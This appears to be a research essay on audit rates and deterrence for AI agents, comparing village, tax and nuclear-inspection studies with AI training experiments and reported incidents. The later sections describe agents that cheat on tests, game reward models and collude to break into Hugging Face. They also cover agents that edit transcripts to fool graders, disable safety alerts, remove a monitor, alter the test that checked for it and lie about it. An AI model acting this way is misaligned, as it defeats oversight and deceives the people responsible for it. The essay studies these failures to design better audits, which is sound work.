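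### Hidden review of answers the auditor passed

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard against an auditor that stops looking for errors. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a judge, which could be a person or a more expensive automated procedure. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a small probability, ρ. The draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision whether to flag it are final, so neither model knows the result in advance. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both models can lose reward.

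Suppose the random review rate ρ is 2% and the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers. A wrong answer then reaches the judge 60.8% of the time. If the auditor stops flagging, random review still sends 2% of wrong answers to the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes and the solver gains 1 from guessing, the penalty would then have to exceed 50 to deter the solver, compared with about 1.6 when the auditor flags 60%.

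The judge's mistakes matter more when the auditor is inaccurate. Suppose the auditor flags every correct answer and no wrong ones, and the judge mistakenly marks 3% of the correct answers it reviews as wrong. A correct answer then has a 3% chance of being punished and a wrong answer has a 2% chance, so a larger penalty would push the solver towards wrong answers.

Random review also lets the overseer estimate how many errors the auditor misses. If the auditor passes 9,000 answers, a 2% review covers about 180 of them. Each error found represents about 50 in the full set, so finding three gives an estimate of about 150. The estimate is unbiased if the judge is right, but very noisy, since one more error would raise it to 200. The design is sensible, but Agarwal and colleagues report no experiment with it, so there is no evidence of how two learning models would respond to it.

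### Audits of a model that learns to please its grader

The second training study varies the audit rate directly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines a common training method in which a reward model, itself trained on comparisons between answers, scores everything the language model writes. The language model can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare the score with that of two larger reward models, which they treat as the measure of true quality. Rent is the amount by which the score exceeds true quality, measured in standard deviations. An answer that scores 2 with the ordinary reward model and 0.5 on true quality has a rent of 1.5.

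Without audits, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score during training was rent. Its form depended on what the reward model rewarded. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and language models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and language models trained on it did not answer 67% to 98% of plain factual questions. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

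An audit replaces the ordinary score with the true-quality score and subtracts a fine for rent above a tolerance. Wang and colleagues tried audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 for each unit of rent above the tolerance, so that the rate multiplied by the fine was always 1. Each of these conditions had three training runs, all with a policy (the language model in training) of 1.7 billion parameters. Two other language models judged the final answers against those from before this training:

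| Audit rate | Fine | How often the judges preferred the trained model | Share of the gain in score that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | None |

Frequent audits with small fines produced better answers than rare audits with large ones. The win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare audits still halved the share of rent, so they changed the model's behaviour even though they hardly improved its answers.

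Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against Becker's view that certainty and severity can substitute for each other. However, the three conditions weren't equally strong deterrents. An audit takes away an answer's rent as well as imposing the fine, so more frequent audits remove more of the gain. With the audit rate times the fine fixed at 1, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance lowers the expected reward by 0.02 at a 2% audit rate and by 0.20 at a 20% rate. Becker's theory would therefore also predict less rent at the 20% rate.

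More frequent audits also put more true-quality scores into training. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of those scores alone by running audits without a fine, which raised the win rate by only 1.4 points at a 5% audit rate. That suggests the fine caused most of the improvement at 5%, but they didn't run the same test at 20%.

The paper attributes part of the difference to noise in training. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate gave about ten audits per step, and one huge fine could dominate the update. This reason for preferring more frequent audits to larger fines applies only to a model that learns from its rewards.

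Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever its score was more than a set amount above the score from a second reward model. The judges preferred these models 73.1% of the time, but the targeted audits covered 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, random and targeted checks did about equally well.

A predictable threshold could also teach the model to stay just below it. Economists look for this among taxpayers by counting how many report amounts just under a limit. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

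The policies in the study had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the audit experiments used only one policy and one reward model. The prompts were ordinary user requests and the audits happened inside the reward calculation, so the study shows deterrence through training. A much larger model might also learn to exploit the true-quality scores, or work out from its training that audits exist. We can't predict how such a model would behave from small models that never face a choice about whether to take a known risk.

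### Telling an agent about audits

Experiments on deterrence at the moment of action don't retrain the model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), each of twelve models acts as a purchasing assistant and chooses a supplier of printer toner. A regulation requires environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charges $2,800, so a violation saves the company $2,400.

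Some prompts also describe an audit as "unlikely" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. Under the smallest fine, a company that keeps its savings would break the rule unless an audit was certain. Under the largest fine, it would comply if the chance of being fined was above one in three.

One model, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to this calculation when the prompt stated the rule as a command, complying 34% of the time under the small fine and 100% under the large one. But it also complied 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned no fine, and GPT-OSS-120B complied every time with or without the small fine. When the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed, adding the small fine reduced compliance in half of the models, from 93% to 40% in one and from 60% to 8% in another.

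The simplest deterrence theory can't explain why a fine would increase violations. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that the fine turns a prohibition into a price. The models may also have assumed stricter enforcement when the prompt didn't mention any. In either case, an overseer that announces weak enforcement may do worse than one that only states the rule. But when Grok 4.1 Fast learned that another company had been fined, its compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%.

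These results show that some models take stated enforcement into account when they act. The effect of the audit rate alone is unclear, because the likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine always changed together. Each combination had at most 25 usable trials, so individual percentages could be off by about ten points. The company would pay the fine, so the test is closer to deterring an operator through its agent than to deterring an AI system that cares about its own fate.

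Telling a model that it is monitored can also reduce cheating, even without a penalty. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 coding tasks whose tests no honest program could pass. The model cheated on 22, each time by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. When told that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, it cheated on 8 of the same tasks. It cheated on 6 when told to expect human review, and on 6 when told only that the session was recorded.

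A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests brought the number down to 1. This makes it harder to attribute the notices' effect to deterrence, since they may have worked mainly by making clear that cheating was unwelcome. Ghosh also specified no audit rate and no consequence for cheating, so the model had little basis for calculating whether cheating was worth the risk.

Other experiments found weak effects or none. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally made collusion only marginally less severe. In one case, an agent whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded significantly more when told that its reasoning would be monitored.

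In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, 240 runs in all, and found no detectable effect from describing incentives in the prompt. If the descriptions made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 62% of the time. The experiment measured task success rather than rule-breaking, so the result bears only indirectly on audits. Su also reports that a set of incentives that included audits cut cheating from 33.3% to 11.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation in which the response to incentives was programmed in, so it isn't evidence that language models respond that way.

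None of these experiments gives an agent a numerical audit rate, varies only that number, and measures violations. There is therefore no direct evidence that a model will comply at a 2% audit rate but not at 1%.

### Violations that training never samples

All the effects in these experiments were on behaviour that was already common, so both training and testing included many violations. The untrained solver gave wrong programs 62% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of the impossible tasks.

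Wang and colleagues' training runs produced about 307,000 answers each. If a model took a catastrophic action once in ten million answers, a run would have a 3% chance of including at least one, and a 20% audit rate would give a 0.6% chance of auditing one. The run would have to be nearly 500 times as long to give a 95% chance of auditing at least one. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the model's rewards never include a fine for an action it didn't take in training.

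Training might still reduce such actions if the model learned a general habit of honesty. Agarwal and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to exploit coding tests later misbehaved more broadly. But the effects of training can also be narrow. In Wang and colleagues' runs without audits, the models changed in ways that raised their reward-model scores, while their tendency to accept a user's wrong answer barely changed. Neither training study measured whether fewer ordinary violations led to fewer dangerous ones.

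An agent that really weighed a stated audit rate could, in principle, apply it to an action absent from its training. A decision about toner is weak evidence that an agent would do this, especially if the action could stop the overseer from imposing any penalty. Developers can also stage opportunities for catastrophic actions in a test environment and count how often the model takes them. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.3%. That bound would apply to real opportunities only if the model behaved the same way in them as in the tests.

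## What audits of people and states show

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly varied the announced chance of an audit in Indonesian villages and measured how much money disappeared. This kind of experiment has not been done with language models.

### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages in East and Central Java each surfaced a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or by claiming wages for people who had worked as volunteers. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, researchers told 283 of the villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that the agency was certain to audit them. The other 325 faced the usual chance of an audit.

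Olken measured how much money went missing separately from the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes at random spots in each finished road, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and worked out the cost at local prices. He also built four short test roads to see how much material builders lose without any theft. The gap between the engineers' estimate and the village's accounts was 27.7% where the chance of an audit was 4%, and 19.2% where an audit was certain.

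Raising the audit rate 25-fold therefore cut the missing money by about 30%, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If audits had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, and one of Olken's three methods of analysis gives a gap of only 4.8 percentage points. When he includes culverts, retaining walls and similar works, all three methods give a gap of about nine points, which chance alone would rarely produce.

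The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The agency did most audits after the engineers had finished measuring, and the villages it also visited during construction did not differ significantly from the others.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew the auditors were coming. Even a certain audit did not guarantee a penalty. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threats were embarrassment when the auditors read their findings to a public meeting and defeat at the next election. Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing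 share to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years.

In the deterrence condition, *p* was 1 but *d* was probably low. If auditors could prove theft one time in ten, raising the audit rate from 4% to 100% would raise *pd* only from 0.4% to 10%. An official who had to repay the stolen money when caught would still profit on average unless the additional penalty was at least nine times the amount stolen.

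Officials also stole in ways that were harder to check. Even where audits were unlikely, they reported almost exactly the true price of materials, which an auditor can easily verify, but inflated the quantities. Theft fell under the audits entirely because officials overstated quantities by less.

The auditors did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30%. Olken suggests that officials who could steal less money may have handed out more jobs, as the violator in a security game moves to the less protected target. But he can't rule out that officials who feared an audit hired people they trusted to work hard.

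In some villages, researchers also tried to get residents to do the checking by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the missing share fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Theft of wages fell, perhaps because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, but theft of materials hardly changed.

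A later analysis complicates this result. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) find that encouraging residents to take part greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that people monitor a project less when they expect a credible audit. If the same happens in firms that run AI agents, an outside audit could partly replace the staff's own checks instead of adding to them.

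### Tax returns in Denmark

Auditors can find some violations without an audit because someone else has already reported the facts. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how much this matters with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

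In Denmark, employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, and the audits found almost no evasion on this income. Evasion was substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to report more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on income that employers and banks reported.

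For most income in the study, people who pay their taxes seem to be unable to cheat rather than unwilling. A computer compares the employer's figure with the taxpayer's, so the chance of detection is already close to 1 and an audit adds little deterrence. Even thorough auditors can miss cash payments, though, so the study probably understates evasion on income that no third party reports.

An overseer of AI agents can use independent records in the same way. If an agent makes payments, the bank's record shows where the money went, whatever the agent reports. Suppose 6,000 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions leave a reliable record with someone else, and a program compares all of these records with the agent's log. The overseer can then spend its 200 daily audits on the other 4,000 actions, which raises their audit rate from 2% to 5%. If the agent gains 1 from a violation, the penalty needed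 to deter it among those 4,000 actions falls from 49 to 19. However, the program only checks that the two records agree, so an authorised-looking payment to the wrong supplier would pass.

### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

Neither field experiment varied the size of the penalty, so neither tested the prediction that a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but the same number of violations. Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that this prediction could explain why many field studies have failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime. Laboratory experiments can test the prediction directly because the experimenter sets every payoff.

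*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports such a test with 196 people in Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each of the rest decided whether to inspect one potential thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. An inspected thief kept the 5 points but paid a penalty, set at 6 points for fifteen rounds and 25 for another fifteen. About half the participants faced the low penalty first, and the others the high one.

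The table compares the equilibrium predictions with what the participants did. The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds in each order of play:

| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
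| Inspection, high penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced both theft and inspection. Tsebelis's argument predicts the fall in inspections, but that fall was much too small to bring theft back to its old level.

Few players chose the best response to how the others played. With a penalty of 25 and an inspection rate of 35%, a theft lost 3.75 points on average, yet people still stole about 40% of the time. With a penalty of 6 and an inspection rate of 52%, a theft gained about 1.9 points on average, but people passed up roughly 40% of their chances to steal. A dislike of stealing could explain why people passed up profitable thefts, but not why they committed thefts that lost points on average.

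Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to people choosing inconsistently. They simulated players who remembered how often their opponents had stolen or inspected and chose whichever option looked better. When these choices had no random element, the theft and inspection rates swung widely but averaged out close to the equilibrium, so a heavier penalty didn't reduce theft. When chance had about half the weight in each decision, the simulation matched the real players well. The researchers chose that weight to fit data they already had, and the players had little time to learn in fifteen rounds, so other explanations are possible.

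If they are right, heavier penalties may work less well on software than on people. If an overseer's program cuts the audit rate whenever violations become rare, and an operator's program looks for the most profitable violation rate, the two might behave more as the paradox of penalties predicts than the people in Leipzig did, because fatigue and whim don't affect programs. An overseer can avoid this problem by keeping its audit rate fixed.

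Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, examines Tsebelis's remedy of changing the inspectors' payoffs instead. With the Leipzig payoffs, raising the inspector's reward from 10 to 20 would cut the predicted theft rate from 50% to 25% and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Players as inconsistent as those in Leipzig would probably also inspect more.

### Certainty and severity

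Outside the laboratory, the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime is stronger than the evidence that its severity does. Daniel Nagin, the criminologist whose 1978 review Tsebelis cited, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more consistently than a longer sentence does. Rauhut and Junker cite a 2003 overview in which Doob and Webster accepted the null hypothesis that longer sentences don't reduce crime. Rauhut and Junker also cite studies that found punishment has an effect, so the question isn't settled.

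In the simplest model, a violator who keeps the gain cares only about *pdF*, so doubling the penalty should deter as much as doubling the chance of detection. Several things could explain why people respond differently. Someone who gives little thought to the distant future will barely distinguish a ten-year sentence from a fifteen-year one. Courts may hesitate to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so a heavier penalty may be imposed less often. Offenders may also know little about the sentences they face.

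These reasons depend on the kind of penalty. Most of the research concerns prison sentences, and the sixteenth year of a sentence is very different from the second half of a fine that a company must pay next month. The evidence for the effect of certainty comes mostly from studies of policing. A police officer on the corner can prevent a burglary by being there as well as by raising the chance of an arrest, whereas an auditor who reads logs afterwards can only raise the chance of getting caught. Cities also tend to hire more police when crime rises, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

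This research gives an overseer of AI agents some support for frequent audits with moderate penalties, but mainly in dealing with operators. The similar result in Wang, Du and colleagues' training experiments may be a coincidence, because their explanation involved noisy training updates, which are unrelated to how people respond to the threat of prison.

Certainty of punishment is also harder to communicate than severity, because a law or contract states the size of the fine, while people usually have to guess how often anyone checks. The Danish letters and the announcements in Java solved this by telling people the chance of an audit. The Javanese auditors then visited one village in each subdistrict early on to show that the announced audits were real.

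### Sampling for missing plutonium

The people in these experiments committed ordinary violations. The nearest human equivalent to a catastrophic action by an AI agent is a state secretly taking nuclear material from a civil programme to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around three quantities.

The first is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The second is the timeliness goal, which is how soon the agency wants to detect a diversion. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, because each takes a different time to turn into weapon parts. The third is the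 detection probability, for which the agency's sampling plans have traditionally used 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on how sensitive the material is and what other safeguards are in place.

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors check 87 cans at random, they miss the diversion only if all four empty cans are among the other 113. The chance of that is

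(113/200) × (112/199) × (111/198) × (110/197) ≈ 10%,

so checking 87 cans gives a 90% chance of detection. A 2% sample, which is four cans, would give only about 8%.

The state could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. Ten times as many cans would then be short, so the inspectors would need to check only 11 to have a 90% chance of picking one. But a can that is 10% short looks full, and a quick test for the presence of plutonium would miss the shortfall, so the inspectors would have to measure the contents accurately. If the state took 40 grams from every can, the inspectors could check any can, but they would need an instrument that could detect a 2% shortfall.

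| How the state takes 8 kg | Cans affected | Cans to check for a 90% chance | Shortfall the check must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties four cans | 4 | 87 | 100% |
| Takes a tenth from 40 cans | 40 | 11 | 10% |
| Takes a fiftieth from every can | 200 | 1 | 2% |
| Empties one can, if each held 8 kg | 1 | 180 | 100% |

The first three rows assume that the check always recognises the shortfall, which gets harder further down the table. In the last row, a single can holds enough material for a bomb, so the inspectors have to check 90% of the store. An agent that can do catastrophic harm with a single command is in the same position as the state in that row. Sampling works fairly well for the other stores only because the material comes in portions too small to be dangerous by themselves.

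An overseer can sometimes divide an agent's power in the same way. If an agent could move at most $10,000 in one payment, it would need 100 payments to steal $1 million. Random audits would then give the overseer 100 chances to catch it instead of one, as long as the results came back in time.

### Seals, cameras and time to respond

Nuclear inspectors combine random sampling with seals and monitoring. After measuring a can of plutonium, they may attach a seal that can't be opened without leaving a trace, so on later visits they can check the seal instead of measuring the plutonium again. Cameras and radiation monitors cover the store between visits. These measures apply to every can in view, so a diversion can be detected even if the inspectors sample other cans.

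Surveillance also makes it harder to plan around inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an operator can see a visit but may not be able to see an inspection done by instruments or remote surveillance.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a seal is a log that the agent cannot rewrite without leaving evidence. A permission system that blocks large transfers until someone approves them is stronger than a seal, because it prevents the action instead of only revealing it. Both work only if the agent has no other way to reach the money or data, just as a camera at one door of a store doesn't record what leaves through another.

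Inspectors also gain time because nuclear material takes work to turn into a weapon. A state that has taken plutonium oxide still needs weeks to turn it into metal parts, and other states can apply pressure during those weeks. Spent fuel takes longer because the state must first separate the plutonium. An agent that deletes a database has no further work to do after the violation, so the overseer would have to build in the delay, for instance by keeping backups.

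Safeguards have still failed in two ways. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, while inspectors checked the material it had declared. Even checking every declared can would not have found equipment in an undeclared building. The agency later obtained wider powers in many countries, including access to more sites and the right to collect dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. An AI agent that starts a process outside its monitored environment creates the same problem, because the overseer samples from logs that do not include that process.

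In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Other governments had years of warning but could not agree on a penalty that would stop it. An overseer who could detect an AI agent's violations but had no authority to suspend it would have the same problem.

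It is also very hard to say how many states the inspections have deterred. Most countries under safeguards have never tried to build a bomb, but many may never have wanted one. Nobody can repeat Olken's experiment on states by telling a random half of governments that inspections are certain and leaving the rest with a 4% chance of one.

### From villages and states to AI agents

The results from Java and Denmark apply most directly to operators, which are firms run by people. A firm can lose money, customers and contract renewals, so an announced audit would probably change its behaviour. The firm would probably also pay less attention to whatever the auditors never check.

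A language model is a much less certain case. The strongest response in Java came where village heads were about to face an election. A model doesn't face elections or shaming by neighbours, so we can infer almost nothing from the size of Olken's effect about how strongly a model would respond to the same audit rate.

Villages also make their decisions separately, while copies of one model may not. If 1,000 independent officials each have a 20% chance of stealing, about 200 will steal, and the total will hardly vary from year to year. If 1,000 copies of a model receive the same opportunity and reason in the same way, there could be almost no violations one day and almost 1,000 the next. An average measured over many separate people can't be used to predict such a jump. But the similarity also helps the overseer, because one confirmed violation is a good reason to suspend every copy until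 someone has investigated.

All the experiments measured violations that happen often. Money was missing from most village projects, taxpayers file every year, and the players in Leipzig had thirty chances to steal. A 30% reduction is valuable when the harm comes in many small amounts. But suppose the same reduction applied to an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of attempting an action that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss would fall from $100,000 to about $70,000, and the overseer would have to audit every action even for that. If the same audits finished before the actions took effect and recognised 61.7% of violations, as Zhang, Yang and Xu's auditor did for whole runs, they would reduce the expected loss to about $38,000 even if they deterred no violations.

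## What the records of deployed AI agents show

Some AI companies already audit most of the activity of the coding agents their own staff use, far more than a 2% sample. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an automated monitor, a strong language model, reviewed about 99.9% of this traffic with a delay of about 30 minutes. In April, Anthropic described two automated stages of review, after which people read about thirty summaries a week. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) collected these figures from the companies' own documents.

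Automated review can therefore approach full coverage while human review remains a tiny sample. Thirty summaries a week is about four a day, and people see only the cases that the automated stages pass on. High coverage doesn't guarantee detection. Suppose a monitor reviews 99.9% of actions and recognises 61.7% of the violations it reviews, the rate at which Zhang, Yang and Xu's auditor flagged unsafe runs. It would miss about 57 of 150 violations, even though it had reviewed nearly all of those it missed.

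The delay limits what the monitor can prevent. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about 200 more in half an hour. Both companies described reviewing a session after it ended, so the result could arrive after an engineer had merged the agent's code. Some of Anthropic's agents work for a day at a time, so a review at the end of the session could come many hours after the violation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes stricter rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models of the stronger Astra class, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. These rules don't show how much the monitors actually cover. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is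 false. If the alert itself took 30 minutes to arrive, the agent in the example could take about 400 actions before anyone stopped it.

A monitor that examines each action before it runs avoids this delay. METR has described one that pauses the agent and asks a person to decide whenever an action looks harmful. According to The Indian Express, METR found that it could fail in four ways: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, it may never reach the monitor, it may evade detection, or a human reviewer may approve it by mistake. If the system avoided each of these failures 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would stop about 81% of violations.

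Detection can also get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it. Carlucci and colleagues note that a new model may behave differently from the one its monitor was designed for. They also expect staff to remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, for the same reason that an overseer who can't commit to auditing cuts audits that find nothing. They worked from published descriptions and haven't confirmed that either problem occurs inside the companies.

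### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, but its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. For those agents, the audit rate was zero. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI later traced the first such message to 12 May, during training. People noticed parts of what was happening several times:

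| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought down the package server | OpenAI's security team, which rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until after 19 July |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
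| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring |

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. The leaders who handled the server failure in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen signs of it in May. The detection probability in an audit model should therefore be the probability that an audit leads someone to act. A reviewer who recognises a violation but doesn't reach anyone with the authority to stop it adds little to that probability.

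METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

A reasonable random sample would probably have included some of these violations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 3% of them, and 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. Analysing 100 transcripts might have cost about $30,000, since the investigators' AI analysis cost roughly $300 per transcript. To prevent the break-in to Hugging Face's servers, reviewers would have had to read the transcripts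 while the agents were still running, but the agents spent more than two days on the board before they broke in.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. But even a delay of several hours would have left time to intervene.

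### Evidence the agents left behind

Enough evidence survived for investigators to reconstruct most of the attack, but this may have depended on whom the agents were trying to fool. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to mislead the automated grader, not human investigators. The agents tried to change the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing their recorded reasoning, where they often described the plan openly.

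Agents altered tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, and the altered results were all small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators found no agent that had managed to erase its earlier actions, though they couldn't rule it out. Later, in October, The Indian Express reported that researchers had found agents hiding hacking attempts by erasing records or making them inaccessible. An overseer therefore shouldn't count on having evidence after future incidents just because it survived this one.

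The threatened penalty also did little to deter agents that thought they had already been disqualified, and recruiters persuaded them by arguing that the penalty no longer mattered. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest of the group.

The simple inspection game counts only the violator's own gains and losses. Suppose an agent would lose 1 by failing its task, but its experiment has a 1% chance of helping 500 others to pass. If it values each of their passes at a quarter of its own, its expected gain is 1.25, which is more than it would lose. A penalty on that agent alone would therefore have to be larger than the usual calculation suggests. This is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, since nobody measured how much they valued one another's success.

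The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, but an overseer who relied on agents to report one another would have received no reports.

### Access to the Medicare portal

In September, it emerged that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When the site blocked one route, the agent tried another. Chetan Arora, a software security researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring should have flagged this sequence as a warning sign.

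A reviewer who looks at single actions could easily miss the connection between a failed request and a second request to the same site, because each is routine. A 2% sample of individual actions would have a 0.04% chance of including both.

OpenAI kept records of its agents' actions but didn't notice the violation in time. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, as saying that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". Neither ITPro nor The Indian Express gives a date for the access, so their accounts don't show how long it went undetected.

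OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of past data for similar cases, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month. It has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interfered with the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. Both cases happened during internal coding work and affected no outside organisation. OpenAI detected each one the same day, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

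In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher had asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn staff feedback into test tasks and told it not to send messages on the workplace chat system. While repairing a fault in the process, the agent decided that this instruction also covered safety alerts and switched them off. The monitor kept running and storing its findings, but its alerts no longer reached the people who needed them.

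Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving a program to new code, although another agent had warned it not to disable monitoring even temporarily. It also altered a test that should have confirmed the monitor was still there, and left the removal out of its report. When the user asked, it denied removing the monitor. OpenAI called this denial a false statement.

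OpenAI's system rated neither case severe enough to stop the work automatically. The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI has since changed its automatic reviewer to stop attempts to disable monitoring, and is building a system that will end any process that lacks the required monitoring.

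Here the agents changed the audit rate themselves, whereas the audit models assume that the overseer chooses it and the agent responds. A monitor that covers 99.9% of actions leaves a small risk if the unchecked actions are typical of the rest, but if an agent can decide which actions go unchecked, the violations may be concentrated among them. OpenAI had known since March that its coding agents could inspect their own safeguards and try to change them.

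The agents may have followed an instruction too literally, or they may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI is testing for such a tendency and told reporters that it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A threatened penalty may discourage an agent that wants to avoid monitoring, but it does little to deter one that thinks it is following orders.

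### When belief in an audit encourages an attack

An agent that expects an audit may attack the records the auditor will use. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (October 2026) models this problem mathematically, based on the Hugging Face incident. A mean-field game has so many players that each responds to the group as a whole instead of to particular opponents.

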